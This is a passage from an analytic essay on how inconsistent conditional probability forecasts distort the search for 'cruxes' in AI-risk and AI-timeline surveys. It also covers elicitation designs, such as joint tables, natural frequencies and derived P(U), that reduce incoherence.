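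The questions about 2050 to 2070 look much better, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two rounds, and five of the eight forecasters were individually very consistent. But one extreme score that hardly changes can produce a high correlation, and the top question in this set owed its position to a single forecaster in both rounds. Excluding the two top-ranked questions, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

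Rosenberg and colleagues also asked twice, in almost the same words, whether an evaluator would find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The concerned group's median score was similar in the ten-minute and one-hour versions, at 1.74% and 1.35%, but the sceptics' median rose eighteenfold, from 0.05% to 0.90%.

But six questions in that study had a median score of exactly zero in both groups, because many participants gave the same forecast of U with and without C. One was whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release. The concerned group thought this 80% likely, so even a small inconsistency would have produced a noticeable score. Evidently, at least half of the group made no such error. People who see no connection between C and U can repeat their P(U), and then imputation gives the right result.

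### Why the top score is the least trustworthy

Picking the highest-scoring of many questions tends to select one with a large error. If 33 errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest is on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Errors in either direction raise the score, so the relevant error is the largest of either sign, which averages about 2.4 standard deviations.

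Suppose a forecaster puts U at 30% and answers 33 questions, the number of quick questions in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. None of the questions is relevant to U, each has a P(C) of 50%, and the forecaster's errors in P(U|C) have a standard deviation of five points. An error of five points gives a question a score of about 1% of the maximum. The largest of the 33 errors will typically be nearly 12 points, which gives a score of 5.5%. The highest-scoring question will therefore look like a good crux even though it has no value.

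In FRI's concerned group, the median score for each person's own best question was 5.29%, almost the same as in this imaginary case. Rosenberg and colleagues present that figure as evidence that at least half the group had a question worth 5% of a perfect oracle. They may be right, but scores chosen because they are each person's best are the most exposed to selection effects. At a P(C) of 20%, which is more typical of the group, errors would have to be about twice as large to have the same effect. Errors that large are not implausible for ten-minute answers, but nobody has directly measured the errors in this group.

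A group's median score is safer than its mean. One person's error can raise an irrelevant question's mean enough to put it at the top, but raising its median that far would take substantial errors from at least half the group. Errors also matter less when the real differences between questions are large. If real differences and errors contribute equally to the variation in scores, about half of the top question's lead over the average question will be error. If the real differences are much larger, the top question will usually belong there.

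The concerned group's top question for 2030 is probably a real crux. It asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Everyone in the group who answered it would become less worried if the researchers did so, while random errors would have raised some people's estimates and lowered others'. The median score came from a participant with the alias Riley, who put P(U) at 30%, P(C) at 20% and P(U|C) at 15%. Only an error of 15 points would make the question irrelevant to Riley. The size of the score is less certain, since a P(U|C) of 20% instead of 15% would have cut it from 2.43% to 1.0%.

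Rosenberg and colleagues tested their rankings by randomly drawing new groups of eleven from their participants, allowing repeats. This question stayed near the top for the concerned group, but much of the order lower down was noise. The test shows how much a ranking depends on who took part. But every new group reuses the same answers, so if a question tends to confuse people in a way that raises its score, it will rank high in the new groups too.

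McCaslin and colleagues avoided part of the problem by collecting new answers after choosing their questions. Errors in the first round could affect which questions reached the second, but could not directly raise their scores there. Their main result was that their questions about 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites, and the new answers make this more credible. The same reasoning does not apply to rankings within the second round, where they found no statistically significant differences between individual questions.

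### How errors hide real cruxes

Errors can also lower the score of a question that matters. Suppose C is 80% likely, and a forecaster, after careful thought, would give U a 35% chance with C and a 10% chance without it. P(U) is then 30%, and the question scores 4.6% of the maximum. If the forecaster has only a few minutes and answers 30% for P(U|C), because they mostly expect C anyway, the imputed P(U|not C) is also 30%. The score falls to zero, and the researcher doesn't learn that the forecaster would give U only a 10% chance without C.

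The kind of noise that Costello and Watts describe makes cruxes look weaker in a similar way. With P(C) at 50%, it can turn conditional forecasts of 60% and 20% into average answers of about 55% and 29%, which cuts the score from 13% to 5%. Individual answers vary around these averages, which can raise the score again.

Some of the zero scores in Rosenberg and colleagues' study may conceal cruxes. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Yet two questions about this tendency had a median score of zero in both groups. The researchers suspect that the wording of the questions was responsible. One participant complained that the probabilities depended so much on who judged the outcome that the forecast was "essentially meaningless". Clearer questions might have revealed a connection.

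A hidden crux is harder to discover than a spurious one because researchers usually stop asking about it. McCaslin and colleagues cut 75 questions to a short list partly on the basis of the one-minute forecasts. Every superforecaster gave the question about deep learning revenue a score of zero in that round. It stayed in only because colleagues standing in for the study's experts had ranked it highly, and it then came second among the superforecasters' questions for 2030. To check the selection, the researchers also included a question picked at random from those that had done badly with both groups. It turned out to be the experts' second most informative question for 2030.

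### Expected agreement between two people

Similar problems affect the value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much two people's disagreement about U is expected to fall once both learn whether C happened. Rosenberg and colleagues' best-known VOD result is that one of their top cruxes, the question about AI systems copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, should close about 5% of the gap between the two camps. That figure comes from one pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

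| | P(U) | P(C) | U given C | U given not-C (imputed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

The pair now disagree by 22.7 points, and would disagree by about 30 points if C happened and 19 if it did not. To average these outcomes, Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two values of P(C) into one, 22.2%, by taking the geometric mean of the odds. They measure disagreement with log scores and find that it falls by 5.35%, which they express as 1.2 of the 22.7 points. A plain average of the differences in points gives a fall of 1.04 points.

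Lowering Yael's P(U|C) by two points, from 30.5% to 28.5%, raises the imputed conditional from 19.4% to 20.3% and cuts the expected fall in disagreement by about a quarter. The fall shrinks from 5.35% to 4.1%, or from 1.2 points to 0.9 on the researchers' measure. In the plain average, it shrinks from 1.04 points to 0.76. Yael wrote of the P(U|C) forecast, "I'm really confused", and acknowledged that it conflicted somewhat with another answer.

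The result depends just as much on P(C). The expected change in Yael's forecast is zero under her own probabilities, as it must be for anyone whose probabilities are coherent. Her forecast falls on average only because the calculation uses a P(C) of 22.2% instead of her 31.5%, which gives more weight to the outcome that would reassure her. If she had put P(C) at 15%, as Blake did, the expected agreement would have disappeared on both measures.

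The wider data give this crux some support. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, 49 had one or other version of the question as their best source of agreement. But the pairs come from only 22 people, so any error in Yael's answer affects eleven pairs.

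## Spurious cruxes in disputes about AI timelines

Inconsistent answers can mislead a researcher about what a dispute is about. Lena, another hypothetical forecaster, gives transformative AI by the end of 2035 a 50% chance, compared with Omar's 10%. She gives the same candidate crux, automated research at a leading company by the end of 2028, a 50% chance, compared with his 30%. If it happened, she would raise her forecast to 70%, and he said he would raise his to 60%. They seem to agree about what automated research would imply about timelines and to disagree about whether it will happen. A researcher might advise them to argue about the next two years of AI progress, and might expect the news in 2028 to settle much of the dispute.

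Lena's answers are coherent, and her imputed forecast if C does not happen is 30%. Omar's answers violate the conjunction bound, but he could fix this by changing any one of his three answers. For each option, the table shows how far apart the two forecasters would be if he made the smallest change that works.

| Omar's change | Difference now | Difference if C happens | Difference if C does not happen |
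|---|---|---|---|
| U given C falls from 60% to 33% | 40 points | 37 points | 30 points |
| P(C) falls from 30% to 17% | 40 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| P(U) rises from 10% to 18% | 32 points | 10 points | 30 points |

If P(U|C) was wrong, the two would disagree almost as much after research was automated as they do today, and they should argue about what automated research would lead to. If P(C) was wrong, the first diagnosis was roughly right, and they disagree about C even more than they said. If P(U) was wrong, their disagreement about U is a fifth smaller than it appeared.

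Lena and Omar also disagree about how likely transformative AI is to arrive by 2035 without automated research by 2028 (C), though nobody asked them that. If Omar keeps his 10% and thinks that C would raise it, his forecast without C has to be below 10%, at least 20 points lower than Lena's. He then can't agree with her that transformative AI could quite easily arrive by 2035 without C.

Some real disputes seem to be mainly about P(U|C). Epoch AI found in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's developments about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that better benchmark scores may or may not lead to wider effects on society. However, the two camps could have been equally accurate while making different predictions, and one year of progress is a much smaller change than automating a company's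 research. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a similar disagreement in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* about the length of coding task that AI can complete. People disagree strongly about how much this trend will accelerate as effective computing power grows, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

### Milestones that have to come first

In timeline disputes, C is often a step that U seems to require. If U cannot happen without C, then P(U|not-C) is zero and the law of total probability shrinks to

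P(U) = P(C)P(U|C)

Three answers are then enough for a full test of coherence, because everyone knows the fourth number in advance.

Suppose a forecaster says C is necessary for U, then puts P(C) at 40%, P(U|C) at 30% and P(U) at 25%. These answers satisfy the conjunction bound, since 40% of 30% is only 12%. But the other 13 percentage points must come from futures without C, which implies that U has about a 22% chance if C doesn't happen. C may not be necessary. If it is, the forecaster could make the answers consistent by changing P(U) to 12%, P(C) to about 83%, or P(U|C) to 62.5%.

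A researcher who imputes the 22% will get a score below 1% of maximum VOI and conclude that C hardly matters. But if C is necessary and P(U) is really 12%, the score is 33%, so the inconsistency has hidden a crux.

A deadline can also make one event necessary for another. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) cannot arrive by 2050 unless it arrives by 2100, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts with this structure. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its expert panel how likely most panelists were to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition required a commercially available system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median answer was 80%. Assuming it would happen, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance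 by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

Multiplying these medians gives a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% in about 2057, if we draw a straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065. This is rough, because the medians may come from different people. But the post's heading omits the condition and gives 2050 as the median forecast, so a reader whose unconditional median is 2057 could infer a seven-year disagreement that doesn't exist.

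### Deadlines for C and U

The forecaster who gave 40%, 30% and 25% may have been consistent. If the question was about C by 2028, C could still arrive in 2031 and lead to U by 2035. The forecaster could then believe that U requires C and still give a 22% chance of U without C by 2028.

Asking the forecaster for the probability of C by 2035 would show what else this defence commits them to. Suppose they say 60%. There is then a 20% chance that C arrives after 2028 but by 2035, and these futures must account for the missing 13 points. U would have to follow by 2035 in 65% of them, compared with only 30% of the futures where C arrives earlier and leaves more time. If a late C is no more likely than an early one to lead to U by 2035, the forecaster must think C at least 83% likely by 2035.

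Deadlines can also exaggerate a disagreement about C. If one person expects automated research in the middle of 2028 and another expects it in the middle of 2029, the first may give C a 70% chance by the end of 2028 and the second a 30% chance. A year's delay may make little difference to either person's forecast for 2035, even though these probabilities look like opposing views.

People may also estimate P(U|C) as if the deadline for U were later than it is. Omar might think that transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years of automated research, and give that as his P(U|C). But if C happens at the end of 2028, only seven years remain. If the chance is the same in every year, 60% over ten years is 47% over seven. That correction alone would not make Omar's probabilities coherent, because 30% of 47% is still 14%.

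### Long chains of steps

Some forecasters calculate P(U) by listing every step on the way to it. If U requires three steps and nothing else, then

P(U) = P(first) × P(second | first) × P(third | first and second)

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, reaches its conclusion by multiplying a longer list of probabilities, including a 60% chance of inventing the algorithms and a 46% chance of massively increasing chip and power production. Critics call this approach the multiple-stage fallacy because they think it nearly always gives too low an answer.

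The product is too low if people give each step the probability it would have on its own. Suppose U requires five steps, and a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to develop. Each step has a 90% chance of success if AI is easy to develop and a 30% chance if it is hard. Any one step is therefore 60% likely, and multiplying five such probabilities gives 8%. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together. All five succeed 59% of the time if AI is easy to develop and 0.2% of the time if it is hard, so P(U) is 30%. The correct factors are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%, which rise because each earlier success is evidence that AI is easy to develop.

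In the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one commenter argued that cheap AI and mass production of chips are strongly correlated, and that probabilities can be multiplied only if the events are independent. The authors agreed that the two are correlated but replied that they had allowed for this. Their 46% for chip production was conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and their unconditional forecast would have been much lower. They are right about the arithmetic, since multiplication works for any events as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. It is harder to judge whether 46% is high enough, because that requires imagining a world in which several surprising things have already happened.

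The product can also be too low because two steps count the same obstacle. Another commenter asked what the 60% covered, since that step seemed to include practical difficulties that later steps counted again. If a step isn't necessary, the product also leaves out every route that avoids it.

Other mistakes make the product too high. Nine steps with a 90% chance each give 39%, but including a forgotten tenth step with a 50% chance would halve that. People may also judge a detailed story as a whole and find it more plausible than its parts allow, as the Dublin students did when they overestimated the chance of two kinds of weather occurring together. Forecasters who make that mistake would get a better estimate by multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

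*AI Timelines*, a written dialogue that Habryka published in 2023, contains a related argument between three forecasters, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo held that the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long things take, applies to forecasts made by imagining a series of steps and not to forecasts that extend a trend. He thought short scenarios were most susceptible to it. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, so he doubled the time and made 2027 his median. Cotra and Erdil thought he still left too little room for delay.

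A dispute about correlation can mislead the search for cruxes because it doesn't show up in the probability of any single step. Two people can agree that each of five steps is 60% likely on its own and still put U at 8% and 30%. If a researcher then asks for P(U) given the first step, the person who multiplied the probabilities to get 8% will say 13%, and the other will say 49%. They will seem to disagree about the importance of that step, and the same would happen with any other step.

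### Surveys that give contradictory dates

Groups of AI researchers have given inconsistent timelines. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. *FAQ* (Grace) mentions another round in 2024, and *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The 2023 survey is still useful here because different random groups answered closely related questions.

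One group forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group forecast the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the forecast for occupations should be no later. But the combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* shows that the dates were also in the wrong order in 2016 and 2022, by 75 and 104 years.

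If C is all tasks by 2047 and U is all occupations by 2047, P(U|C) should be close to 100%. P(U) should then be at least about 50%, but the occupations group did not reach that figure until 2116, which breaks the conjunction bound. Nobody answered both questions, so this does not show that any individual was incoherent. Still, Grace and colleagues combined the answers by averaging people's probability distributions. If everyone had considered U at least about as likely as C, the averages of two similar groups should have shown the same.

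*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the 69-year difference among the effects of framing, but Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused it. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group had first considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may have led them to give later dates. Researchers' estimates of how far their own areas had come suggested human-level performance in about 19 years, which is much closer to the forecast for tasks.

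The survey also asked for the same belief in two ways. Some participants saw fixed years and gave a probability for each, and the others saw fixed probabilities and gave a year for each. For all tasks, the 50% date was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities.

This matters when a researcher takes P(U) from one kind of question and P(U|C) from the other. If we assume the same chance every year, a 50% date 17 years after 2023 means a 39% chance by 2035, and one 34 years after means 22%. Suppose a forecaster affected by this framing gives C a 40% chance and thinks it irrelevant to U. The researcher works out a P(U) of 39% from the forecaster's median year, then asks directly for the chance of U by 2035 given C, and the forecaster answers 22%. The imputed forecast without C is then 50%, so C appears to more than halve the chance of transformative AI. Turning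 years into probabilities adds further uncertainty because fitting curves to people's answers and combining them both involve judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

### Conditional timelines in print

In Habryka's dialogue, the median estimates of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs were 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a scenario, and all three forecasters gave their probability of "AGI by 2027" at each stage, supposing that events had followed the scenario up to that point.

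| Scenario up to this point | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can use a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular general-purpose assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: decent play in some new games at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: AI roughly doubles researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
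| Early 2026: AI heavily automates research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Late 2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Nobody said how likely the stages were, so these answers can't be tested fully, but they imply upper limits on those probabilities. Dividing the first row by the row for automated research shows that Kokotajlo could consistently give the scenario at most a 53% chance of getting that far, Cotra 23% and Erdil 6%. Such a detailed scenario was surely less likely than these limits allow, and Kokotajlo later said that it was not his median prediction. The answers therefore show no contradiction.

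Dividing the probability at one stage by the probability at the next also limits the chance of moving between them. Once AI has doubled researchers' productivity, Erdil can give the next stage at most a 32% chance, because reaching it would raise his probability from 30% to 95%. The limits are 86% for Cotra and 95% for Kokotajlo. Erdil therefore had to doubt that AI that greatly helps researchers would soon replace them, and he said so elsewhere in the dialogue.

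Kokotajlo and Erdil both answered 95% at the stage of automated research, after starting at 50% and 6%. Their answers suggest that, like Lena and Omar, they agreed about what C would mean but disagreed about whether it would happen. When another participant expressed surprise, however, Erdil explained that he had imagined AI doing basically all the work of running a laboratory. If AI automated only the research, his answer would be far below 95%, and perhaps no higher than the 30% of the previous stage. If C is read in that narrower way, he and Kokotajlo disagreed sharply about what it would mean.

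Erdil also came close to giving a set of numbers that can be tested for coherence. He gave a 50% chance that a model based on computing power would capture most of what mattered in AI development (C). He said that if he fully accepted such a model, he would more or less agree with Cotra about remote jobs. If that agreement extended to "AGI by 2027", his P(U|C) would be about 20%. Multiplied by the 50% chance of C, that gives 10%, which is more than the 6% he gave for AGI by 2027 overall. The imputed P(U|not C) would be -8%. But he may have meant only that their medians would match, or had a stricter idea of AGI than doing remote jobs. A P(U|C) of 12% or less would remove the conflict, so this is weak evidence of incoherence.

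Measuring a total-probability gap requires all four numbers from one person, and neither the dialogue nor the expert panel's published medians contain them. The danger to timeline cruxes is therefore inferred from the arithmetic and from experiments on other subjects, and these forecasts do not demonstrate it.

Computer models can produce conditional forecasts without this danger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in November 2026. The evaluation organisation METR had just estimated how fast progress at Anthropic had become, and Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They kept only the simulated futures in their existing model that matched METR's estimates. When they conditioned on the 1.7 alone, the median date for AI that could replace the best human researchers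 was February 2027. These forecasts automatically obey the law of total probability, because every simulated future either meets the condition or does not.

Even with coherent probabilities, the event was hard to recognise as a crux beforehand. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, and he had put the chance of these AI researchers arriving before 2029 at 50%. On those figures, the speed-up could have scored at most about 4% of maximum VOI. Besides conditioning on the news, the forecasters also began to look for reasons why their model had been wrong, including faults in its structure, and someone who changes the model may arrive at a different P(U|C) from the one the old model gave.

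Their main forecast is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. All of them think that, without one, AI able to replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027. Suppose one person gives this a 60% chance if there is no slowdown, and another gives it a 45% chance overall. If the second person thinks a slowdown is 30% likely and would cut the chance to 10%, then both people give it a 60% chance without a slowdown.

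## Ways of asking that reduce incoherence

Omar's three answers could not all be right, but he would not learn this from a survey that only stores them. If the researcher does the arithmetic during the survey, Omar can still explain what he meant. The table compares six ways of asking about four candidate cruxes with the same U.

| Design | Numbers to state | Contradictions it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
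| Three numbers per crux, with the fourth imputed | 9 | Only those that push the imputed conditional below 0% or above 100% |
| All four numbers per crux | 13 | Any total-probability gap |
| Three numbers, with a prompt to revise | 9, plus revisions | Those that the software checks for |
| Joint scenarios | 33 | Any gap, and conflicts with earlier answers about single cruxes |
| Counts of imagined futures | 13 | Any gap, in a form the forecaster can see |
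| Conditional forecasts first, with P(U) derived | 12 | None for a single crux, but several cruxes may give different values of P(U) |

Asking for extra probabilities takes a lot of respondents' time. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters to spend about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, or more than four hours in total. Their experts had less time and chose between versions with three and six questions. The experts were also much more eager to suggest cruxes than to judge them.

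### Cross-impact analysis

Forecasters first met this problem in the 1960s. Gordon (1994) traces the cross-impact method to 1966, when he and Olaf Helmer asked whether forecasts could account for how future events affect one another. Their first version was a game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotion. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event on a card happened, then turned the card over to see the effect on other events.

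Later versions used a matrix of conditional probabilities, usually from experts. A study of n events has n² - n ordered pairs, so 40 events, the top of the usual range, require 1,560 conditional probabilities. SMIC, a 1974 version, required the probability of each event on its own, given that another event happened, and given that it did not. For any pair, these include all four numbers in a crux calculation.

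It soon became clear that experts' answers could conflict. Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out the conditions that a set of answers must meet and expressed misgivings about practice at the time. Gordon checks answers against the conjunction bound and the matching upper limit. When answers break either one, he lets the participants decide which judgment to change, and he regards what they learn from this as one of the method's main benefits.

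Conditional probabilities can be within these limits and still be incoherent. In Gordon's illustrative matrix of four events, all twelve conditional probabilities are within the limits, but for all six pairs of events, the two ways of calculating the probability that both happen give different results. For example, event 1 has a probability of 25% and event 2 a probability of 40%. Event 1 becomes 60% likely if event 2 happens, which gives a 24% probability that both happen. Event 2 becomes 50% likely if event 1 happens, which gives only 12.5%. A cross-impact study can detect this because it elicits both P(U|C) and P(C|U), whereas the FRI surveys elicited only P(U|C).

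Gordon also points out that the question about P(U) is ambiguous. An expert may allow for the chance that other events happen, or may judge U as if none of them will. Some cross-impact studies deliberately ask for the second kind of judgment and let a computer add the effects of the other events. An expert who gave that kind of judgment in an ordinary survey would be stating P(U|not-C). If Ruth did this with a P(C) of 50%, a P(U|C) of 60% and a P(U|not-C) of 20%, she would put P(U) at 20% instead of 40%, and her answers would look incoherent because she had misunderstood the question.

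### Asking about both outcomes

Asking for P(U|not-C) adds only one number per crux and makes any gap measurable. It may also prevent some gaps, because a forecaster who has to say what happens without C can't easily forget that outcome. In experiments by Murphy and colleagues, people who had written down a probability for every child were about twice as likely to take both children into account.

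One weakness of the question is that it involves an event not happening, which Khemlani and colleagues found to be a source of inconsistency. A researcher can reduce this by describing what happens instead. For Ruth's crux, not-C could be worded as "at the end of 2028, people are still doing or directing most of the research at every leading AI company".

The public version of FRI's questions uses this design. On the forecasting website Metaculus, McCaslin and colleagues posted the ultimate question, four of their most informative indicators, and a conditional pair linking each indicator to the ultimate question. These supply all four numbers for each crux, so anyone can compare the community's P(U) with the value its other three forecasts imply. A gap would be hard to interpret, though, because different people may have answered different questions. Checking whether individuals were coherent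 would require each person's four answers.

### Prompts to revise

Even superforecasters need their answers checked for coherence. McCaslin and colleagues report that their forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent conditional forecasts, and implied that C and U together were more likely than U alone. The survey software checked each set of answers for this error and asked the forecaster to revise any that contained it, but it prompted only once per question. If the answers were still incoherent at the end of the survey, the researchers contacted the forecaster and asked for another revision.

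This procedure catches Omar, whose answers break the bound. It would miss a forecaster whose P(U|not-C) was far from the imputed value, as long as the imputed value was possible. It also doesn't show which number to change. If Omar learns from the prompt only that his answers conflict, the easiest response is to lower P(U|C) until the message goes away. At 33% he would pass, but his answers would imply that C comes first in 99% of the futures with transformative AI by 2035, and the crux would score 39% of maximum VOI. If he thinks C would come first in 90% of them, P(U|C) should be 30% and the score should be about 28%.

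The layout of a survey can also influence which probability forecasters change to remove an incoherence. McCaslin and colleagues asked for P(U) at the start, together with a guess at what the experts would say. According to a footnote, respondents could not revise "this forecast" later, which may refer to P(U) or only to the guess. If it refers to P(U), forecasters could correct an incoherence only by changing P(C) or P(U|C), even if they had come to think P(U) was wrong.

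A better prompt would show forecasters what their answers imply and let them change any answer. Omar would see that his answers imply 18 futures with both C and U but only 10 with U, which is impossible. After he lowered P(U|C) to 33%, he would see that C now comes first in 99% of the futures with U, and he could say whether he believes that.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to make eliciting and summarizing such forecasts cheaper. An AI interviewer could calculate these implications after every answer and ask about them in ordinary language. It should not suggest a replacement for the faulty number, because a tired forecaster might accept it, and the study would then record the model's forecast.

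### Tables and scenarios that must add up

A joint probability table lists every combination of C and U. Ruth's last three answers produce this one:

| | U happens | U does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C happens | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| C does not happen | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The bottom row conflicts with her stated P(U) of 30%, and she can see where the 40% comes from.

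*Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making* (Moskowitz and Sarin, 1983) tested a table of this kind as an aid. It compared people's conditional probabilities, collected in several controlled settings, with the conditions that coherent answers must satisfy, and found frequent violations. Consistency depended on whether people reasoned from cause to effect or from effect to cause, and on whether one event made the other more or less likely. The table significantly reduced the number of inconsistent responses. This is the most direct evidence that a way of asking can help, although a significant reduction can still leave many contradictions.

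The table's totals probably matter more than its cells. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) tried several ways of asking how likely three independent events were to happen together. However he asked, fewer than half of the respondents consistently gave an answer no higher than their probability for the least likely event. In *Conditional Versus Joint Probability Assessments*, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1984) also found frequent violations when people estimated joint probabilities, which the table reduced too. Anyone who filled in a table with answers like those Zhao and colleagues' online participants gave would see that the two parts of C add up to twice the whole.

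McCaslin and colleagues extended the idea to four cruxes at once. The cruxes were AI systems restricting people's lives, extinction-level pathogens becoming feasible, AI causing more than a million deaths with an ineffective response, and developers having to shut down a power-seeking AI. Each could happen or not, which makes sixteen scenarios. Seven superforecasters estimated the probability of each scenario, and the probability of extinction due to AI in that scenario. The researchers made sure the scenario probabilities added up to 100% and showed each person the P(U) that their answers implied.

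Two of the seven had raised their P(U) since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think working through the scenarios may have caused this, but events in the intervening seven months or more could also have done so. The other five kept their old P(U). That isn't strong evidence of coherence, because the form also displayed each person's earlier answers, so someone who wanted to keep P(U) could adjust the scenarios until the implied figure matched it.

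The group's results also need care because they imply a higher P(U) than the seven people's own forecasts. The researchers averaged the scenario probabilities and the conditional forecasts separately, and together these averages implied a P(U) of 0.94%. The main survey's average was 0.25%, and even with the two increases, the seven people's forecasts can have averaged no more than about 0.8%. The difference may come from the averaging or from gaps that remained in some people's answers.

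Asking about scenarios that combine cruxes can show whether two cruxes provide the same information, which asking about each crux separately cannot. If both the pathogens and the mass deaths happened, the group's forecast would rise from 0.94% to 6.2%. If all four bad outcomes happened, the forecast would be 10.7 times its original value, and if none did, it would be 0.3 times that value. Each added crux doubles the number of scenarios that forecasters must consider.

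| Cruxes | Scenarios | Numbers to state, apart from P(U) | Average probability of a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 6.25% |
| 6 | 64 | 128 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 0.1% |

Simpler answers don't always determine a forecast conditional on several events at once, although Moskowitz and Sarin argue that they do and that researchers therefore don't need to ask for such forecasts. Suppose two cruxes are independent and each has a 50% chance. A forecaster gives U a 30% chance whether or not the first happens, and says the same about the second. These answers allow any forecast for U from 0% to 60% if both happen. A researcher who suspects that two cruxes matter mainly in combination has to ask about the combination.

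### Counting futures instead of stating percentages

Natural frequencies are counts out of the same original total. To elicit P(C) and P(U|C) this way, the researcher asks Omar to imagine 100 futures that are equally likely as far as he knows, and to say in how many C happens and in how many of those U also happens. He would answer 30 and 18, and could compare the 18 with the 10 futures in which he had expected U altogether. The comparison would be harder if the second question began with "of 100 futures in which C happens", because he would then answer 60.

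The evidence for using natural frequencies comes mostly from textbook problems. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage made the breast cancer problem easier by stating it this way, but most people still get it wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss ask why only 24% can solve such problems in natural frequencies, and in their title they blame "frequency phobia" (in *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, edited by Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019).

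Those problems give people figures to combine, whereas a forecaster has to come up with the figures. Counting should therefore help Omar notice that 18 is more than 10, but it gives him no better idea of how often automated research would lead to transformative AI.

The number of futures has to be large enough for the forecaster to answer in whole numbers. Someone whose P(U) is 0.25% can't do that with 100 futures, but with 10,000 the answer is 25. For the crux about escalating deaths caused by AI, a sceptic who gives C a 0.2% chance and puts P(U|C) at 1.3% would need a million futures, of which 26 contain both C and U. Few people have an intuition for 26 in a million, so percentages may work as well in that case.

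Odds are a riskier alternative. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) describes an earlier experiment in which students forecast events over the next few months, such as a fall in the pound. Of the 36 students, 29 were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds, meaning their forecasts were closer to how often such events happened.

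### Deriving P(U) from the other answers

A researcher can avoid the conflict by not asking for P(U). Ruth would give P(C) and the two conditional forecasts, and the researcher would use the law of total probability to calculate a P(U) of 40%. The result is always coherent, and some evidence suggests it is also more accurate.

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, compared the two approaches in two experiments with graduate business students. The students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event, and the researchers mathematically combined the parts of each indirect answer. They repeated the questionnaire to measure reliability and used a quadratic scoring rule, like the Brier score, to measure accuracy. The combined probabilities were more reliable and more accurate than the direct ones.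 The researchers attribute this to smaller random errors and less extreme answers.

It is easy to see why random errors would shrink. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* relates the error in a derived probability to the errors in its parts. For the law of total probability, if the errors are small and independent, the relation is approximately

e² = P(C)² × a² + P(not-C)² × b² + (P(U|C) - P(U|not-C))² × c²

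Here e is the typical error in the derived P(U), and a, b and c are the typical errors in P(U|C), P(U|not-C) and P(C). If Ruth's typical error is five points for each of these three forecasts, the derived P(U) has an error of about 4.1 points, which is better than a direct answer with a five-point error. The advantage disappears when C is nearly certain to happen or not to happen, because the answer then depends almost entirely on one conditional forecast. It also disappears when the conditional forecasts are very far apart. With forecasts of 90% and 10% and a P(C) of 50%, the error would be 5.3 points.

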